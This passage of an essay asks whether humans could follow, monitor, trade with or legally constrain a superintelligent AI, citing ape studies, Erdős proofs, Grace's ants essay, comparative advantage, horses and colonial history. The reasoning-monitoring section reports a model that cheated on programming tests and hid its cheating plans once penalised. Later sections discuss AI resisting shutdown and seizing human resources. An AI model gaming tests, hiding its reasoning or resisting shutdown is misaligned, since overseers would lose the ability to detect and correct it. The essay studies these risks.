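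We can't learn much more than this from neuron counts. A bear has four times as many neurons as a dog but fewer than half as many in the cortex, because most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, and some whales appear to have more than us in the cortex. Counts also leave out how the neurons connect and how fast they work. An AI system has no biological neurons, so we can't place it in the table.

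### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains. One explanation of our abilities is that this makes us better at every kind of thinking. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this against the explanation that young humans are especially good at learning from other people and get most of their later abilities that way.

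In one study, 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half attempted the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

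Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social trials, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33 and 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick and at adding quantities. If a large brain improved all thinking, the children should have been ahead on both sets of tasks.

The social result is open to question. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that studies comparing apes with children usually test the apes in cages and children outside them, and that the groups also differ in age and preparation. Herrmann and colleagues tested the children and some of the apes behind a similar window, but a human always gave the cues, which must have suited the children better.

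Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons scored much like apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. A test on which ravens do about as well as chimpanzees probably doesn't measure whatever lets humans build particle accelerators.

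### What people inherit from each other

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that most of the gap between humans and other animals comes from culture. People do well because each generation copies a huge stock of skills from the one before, including many that nobody could invent alone. He gives the example of the Inuit of northwest Greenland, where an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people. The survivors had the same brains as before, but they no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without for about forty years, though both were extremely useful there, until other Inuit arrived and taught them again.

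Henrich's argument suggests that the gap between humans and apes is smaller at birth than in adulthood, but it doesn't show that the gap is one of degree. In the late 1940s the American psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Signing suits chimpanzees' anatomy better than speech, and later chimpanzees learned a hundred or more signs, but none could take up the rest of human culture.

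A modest advantage in learning from others may therefore have grown, over many generations, into a gap that no teaching can close. An AI system somewhat better than people at absorbing and passing on knowledge might open a similar gap much faster. But unlike Viki, people can already learn from others with no obvious limit on the subject. If a superintelligence were willing to teach, or if people could study its work, they would have a way to follow it that she did not.

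Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn from a far more capable system. Researchers at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions of the same type. The evidence is thin, since the study had only four participants and no comparison group. The grandmasters still could not beat AlphaZero, but they did learn something from it that nobody had taught them before.

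### Checking what nobody could have found

People can often check an answer they could not have found. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a number with 21 digits, is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the result in an afternoon.

Computers can also check proofs that are too long or too strange for people to follow. In a system such as Lean, a small program confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language obeys the rules of logic. A mathematician who trusts that program can accept the conclusion without understanding the proof. Ants have no equivalent, so Conitzer's ants could not have checked the plans for an anteater farm.

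The person checking a proof still has to know what it proves. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős as it appeared on a public list, where it is number 124, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof. The listed version turned out to omit a condition, which made it much easier than the problem Erdős had first posed. The proof was correct, and only people who knew the subject could see that it solved a different problem from the one intended.

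In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved another Erdős problem, number 728, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done so more or less on their own. AI systems have since gone on to harder problems. As they produce more proofs, humans spend a larger share of their work stating correctly what each one should prove.

Most questions that matter to governments, such as whether a treaty will keep the peace, cannot be stated formally in a proof language like Lean. People have to either judge the result later, when it may be too late to change it, or judge the reasoning that led to it.

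### Reading a machine's reasoning

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which no superior species has done for an inferior one. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor the reasoning of another that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught many more cases than one that saw only the model's actions, because the model often wrote down that it was going to cheat. The team then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to stop writing down such plans but often went on cheating.

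Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning without any such pressure. That same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of them, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. But using a hint takes little thought. When a task is so hard that a model has to work through it in writing, it is harder to hide the important steps.

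In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor in this way, though not perfectly. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and the training the researchers studied had not made models much harder to monitor. Those results apply to the models of that time. Developers could lose this advantage by training models to make their reasoning look good, or by letting them reason in some other form because it is cheaper.

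Researchers at Meta had already built a model of the second sort in 2024. It passes lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next without turning them into words. An inspector could record every number in such a system, spend about 32,000 years recomputing them by hand, and still not know what the system was planning.

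## Whether humans would have anything to trade

People buy phones without knowing how they work. Humans might likewise trade with a superintelligence whose reasoning they couldn't follow, as long as they had something it wanted. A common objection is that we don't trade with ants.

### What ants could do for us

In an essay on that reply, Grace (2023) asks why we don't. People usually mean that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did we could just take it. Katja Grace, who also studied how long chess programs took to overtake people, thinks this is mostly wrong. What ants could offer is work, and we can't get that by force. Killing a colony gets us only its dirt and a few crumbs. But if ants would do as we asked, they could:

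- clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings;
- carry glue to a crack in a pipe;
- look for smoke inside walls;
- dig a tunnel under a garden, so that nobody has to dig up the lawn to lay a pipe;
- keep other insects off crops, which farmers have used ants for since about the year 400;
- leave the kitchen before somebody puts down poison.

Ants would also be cheap. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She raises the wage to $5 to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so one colony could clear a day's crumbs for $5, while a human cleaner in the US costs about $35 an hour. These numbers are rough, and few diners would want ants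 on the floor, but sweeping is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

Grace concludes that the real obstacle is communication. People cannot explain a job to an ant colony or offer it a wage. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

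People trade with at least one wild animal that can exchange signals with them. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey-hunters call to a small bird, the greater honeyguide, which leads them to wild bees' nests. The hunters take the honey and the bird eats the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues reported in 2016 that the hunters' traditional call raised the chance of finding a nest from about 17% with other sounds to 54%. The bird knows almost nothing about the people it works with, so Grace seems right that a little communication can be enough for trade.

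AI systems can already talk to people, so humans would not have the ants' main problem, which is being unable to communicate. Grace considers the objection that a superintelligence's concepts might be so far beyond ours that we would count as unable to communicate, and answers that useful deals need few shared concepts. She accepts that AI systems will probably do everything humans can at some point, which would make us less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. But AI could become very powerful well before then, and humans might keep some small jobs in the meantime.

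### Why talking might not be enough

In several parts of Africa, people have stopped following honeyguides, the birds that lead them to bees' nests, because they can buy sugar or keep their own bees. The birds can still find nests, but people no longer need their help. If ants could talk and trade with people, they would probably be harder to replace, since nobody can build a robot as small, cheap and capable as an ant. A superintelligence might well be able to build machines that do what people do, and it would then stop trading with humans, as people stopped following honeyguides.

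Grace's example of offering ants a plate of honey to leave a house also depends on how much trouble it is to kill them. Somebody who could clear the house instantly, without effort, expense or regret, would have no reason to offer them honey. The supply of places to vacate is also limited, since a people who give up land whenever a stronger neighbour wants it eventually have none left.

Humans will have most to bargain with early on, while AI systems still rely on them to make chips and run power stations. They could try to exchange their help for a promised share of whatever the AI systems later gain. This would only work if the systems kept the promise after they stopped needing humans, and if humans knew in advance that they would. Anyone who could tell which AI systems keep their promises could use the same method to avoid building the ones that don't.

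### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Economists have a better argument for continued trade, one that does not require humans to be the best at anything. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if making it requires giving up less of other goods than it would for the other party. David Ricardo explained in 1817 why comparative advantage lets two countries gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently.

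Suppose an AI system and a human can each spend an hour making computer chips or repairing machines:

| | Chips per hour | Repairs per hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 100 | 1 chip |
| Human | 1 | 10 | 0.1 chip |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could make a chip, while the human could make only a tenth of a chip in the time a repair takes her. Say they agree to trade half a chip for each repair. The human does ten repairs and receives five chips, four more than she could have made in the hour. The AI system gives up five chips for repairs that would have taken it the time to make ten, so it gains five.

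Any price between 0.1 and 1 chip leaves both better off. Comparative advantage does not determine where in that range the price will fall, so it does not determine how the two sides divide the gains, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out. At a price barely above 0.1, the AI system would keep almost all of the nine-chip gain from an hour of the human's work, so nine chips is the most it could get from that hour by voluntary trade.

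The human also needs food, water and housing, which take up land and energy that the AI system might want for other uses. If it could turn the resources that sustain her for that hour into 12 chips, it would gain more by taking them than by trading with her at the lowest price, or even by forcing her to work for nothing, because her ten repairs save it only ten chips.

The comparison is simpler when counted in repairs. The AI system can do one repair with the resources it needs to make one chip, so the human's upkeep, which would yield 12 chips, would also yield 12 repairs, and she does only ten. The deciding question is whether the AI system could use the resources for her upkeep to do more of her best job than she does. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight in his MIRI essay. Comparative advantage does not imply that people on Earth could make more from $77 worth of sunlight than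 a superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if they did.

This is also why an AI system's need for people could fade as it improves. Suppose it learns to make twice as many chips and do twice as many repairs with the same resources. The resources used for the human's upkeep would now let the AI system do 24 repairs, while she still does ten. Her comparative advantage is unchanged, because the AI system still gives up one chip for each repair it does.

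Humans could therefore rely on trade for a living only if two things were true:

- human work is worth more than human upkeep;
- taking what humans have is costly or ruled out.

Doing valuable work does not guarantee that humans could trade with an AI system. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that nobody has to trade with someone they can force. If the resources needed to keep the human alive could otherwise make only three chips, the AI system would gain by keeping her alive and working. But it would gain more by forcing her to do the ten repairs than by paying five chips for them, unless guarding her used more chips than it saved. In 1860, American slaveholders held nearly four million people whose work was worth more to the slaveholders than it cost to keep them.

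Large losses from taking her resources may not deter the AI system either, if it suffers them only once. In the example where her upkeep would yield 12 chips, trade at half a chip per repair brings the AI system five chips an hour, so taking her resources brings it seven more. If it lost 10,000 chips through fighting and damage, it would recover them after about 1,430 working hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work.

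### Horses after the engine

Working horses are the best-known case of labour that stopped being worth its upkeep. For a long time, though, new technology did not reduce the overall demand for them. A horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but demand held up because people began to move far more goods. The Liverpool to Manchester railway cut the number of daily coaches between the two cities from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

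The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything a horse did. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 87% in 38 years, from almost 26 million in 1920 to about 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958 (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture, 1959). The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

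Horses kept their comparative advantage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten. If horses cost nothing to keep, a farmer with both should have the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if hauling those ten ton-miles earns less than a day of the horse's keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

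Cheaper feed did not keep horses in work. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it, but horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark says in *A Farewell to Alms* that the value of horses' labour dropped below the cost of their food.

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a "massive upsurge in death" among horses. That probably overstates how violent the decline was, at least at first. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 6% for animal food. By 1956 the share was about 49%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. Few horses alive in 1920 would have survived until 1958 in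 any case, so much of the decline must have come from owners who didn't breed replacements. If humans lost their economic value, their numbers could likewise decline slowly, without any sudden killing.

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people will avoid the horses' fate. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons:

- engines beat horses by about the same factor at every job, whereas AI may be a thousand times better than people at one job and only twice as good at another;
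- people can use new technology to produce more, but a horse can't drive a tractor;
- people own the AI systems and will spend some of the income on things that other people make.

Uneven ability helps people only if there is some job at which they produce more than AI could with the resources needed for their upkeep. Suppose the AI system in the example could make 10,000 chips an hour but could still do only 100 repairs. It would then give up 100 chips for each repair, so the human's wage in chips could rise a hundredfold. But the number of chips it could make with her food and land would rise a hundredfold too. She would still do ten repairs with resources that the AI system could use to do 12. If instead it could do only 50 repairs an hour, it could do just six with those resources, and she would be worth employing. People therefore need AI to stay bad at some useful job, however good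 it gets at everything else.

Tabarrok's point about technology is stronger, because a farmer with a tractor produces far more food than a farmer with a horse. It holds as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. He concedes that his argument is not a proof and capable humanoid robots could undermine it if they replaced workers without making the economy much richer.

His remaining reason, that people own the AI systems, doesn't depend on the value of human work. Horses owned nothing and had no say when farmers sold them. People have property, votes and the ability to protest, so the comparison with horses doesn't show whether people could keep what they own.

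### Trade between colonists and Native Americans

Native Americans owned much that colonists wanted, and the two sides traded for more than two centuries. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) describes trading networks that crossed the continent before Europeans arrived, and currencies that the colonists adopted. In 1637, when coins were scarce, Massachusetts recognized wampum, beads that Native people cut from shells, as legal money. Between 1699 and 1715, Carolina merchants shipped an average of about 54,000 deerskins a year to England, most of them bought from Native hunters.

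These partners could talk, make promises and profit from each other's skills, so they did not have the ants' problem. But the colonists' needs changed. Massachusetts stopped treating wampum as legal money in 1661, once it had more coins, and the deerskin trade shrank as hunters killed too many deer. Meanwhile, a growing number of settlers wanted farmland. Yudkowsky comments that the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

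The difficulty of taking that land changed too. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled disputes over land as a choice between fighting and negotiating. The choice depended on which took fewer resources, as The American Conservative explains. Better weapons on one side made fighting more likely, and clear, widely recognised land rights made a bargain more likely.

The historical record partly fits. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or with a local militia. The federal government built up a standing army during that war, and afterward other people bore much of the risk and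 expense. Another summary of the same research, ICLE's *Raid or Trade?*, dates the change to about 1830, which is too early for the army to be the whole explanation.

Counting treaties also makes the earlier period look more peaceful than it was. Carlos and colleagues describe treaties ranging from fair exchange to outright theft. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed away all the nation's land in the southeast for $5 million. That agreement counts as a treaty, although most Cherokee opposed it.

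Trade probably did delay the loss of land in some places, because it was worth staying on good terms with a nation that supplied furs or fought as an ally. The Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru left far less time for such a relationship to develop. But trade did not stop the settlers from taking the land once they wanted it more than anything its owners sold and could take it at little risk. An AI system that could send machines to do its fighting might be able to take what humans have at even less risk.

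### Whether law could keep taking costly

People who own enough can live without working. A pensioner may sell nothing, but the law stops a younger and stronger neighbour from moving into her flat. If humans still owned land and shares in AI companies when a superintelligence arrived, they could live on rent and dividends even if their work had become worthless, provided that somebody enforced the law.

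In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans should extend some of that law to AI systems. They start with AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. A company that owns such a system has a strong reason to switch it off and replace it with one whose goals are closer to the company's. The system can foresee this and has a strong reason to resist. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

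More severe punishments would not help much, because an AI system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be unenforceable, because the injured side would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a bare right not to be switched off would work, because humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense.

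One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then pay an AI system in computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. As the deals added up, both sides would have more to lose from a war that ended them.

This could work well while each side has something the other needs. Salib and Goldstein think that period may last longer than many people expect, partly because humans would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. But a comparative advantage may not earn a person enough to live on, as the example of chips and repairs shows. If it doesn't, an AI system could gain more from taking humanity's land and energy than from any number of future contracts. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not prevent every conflict.

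The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. He reasoned that machines would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and might hesitate to break it by robbing humans for fear of being robbed next.

American settlers relied on property law with one another and still took Native land. Carlos and colleagues argue that property rights grew stronger for settlers as Congress, the courts, presidents and the army weakened them for Native nations. Settlers did not have to fear that they would lose their own property next, because everybody knew the exceptions applied to Native people. AI systems could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily.

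Law can also fail to protect people when nobody breaks it. In the early nineteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenants because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. The courts sided with the landlords because they owned the land. People who rented their homes and lived on wages would be in the tenants' position if AI systems outbid them for land and electricity.

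Enforcement may eventually depend on AI as well. *Superintelligence and Law* expects AI agents to make decisions that the law has to govern, use contracts and courts for their own purposes, and take over some of the legal system's functions. Suppose a judge orders an AI system to return somebody's land. If other AI systems keep the land registry, run the police force's computers and control its drones, the order will have an effect only if those systems carry it out.

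Courts have always relied on others to enforce their rulings. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia went on applying them, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokee who remained and forced them west, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.
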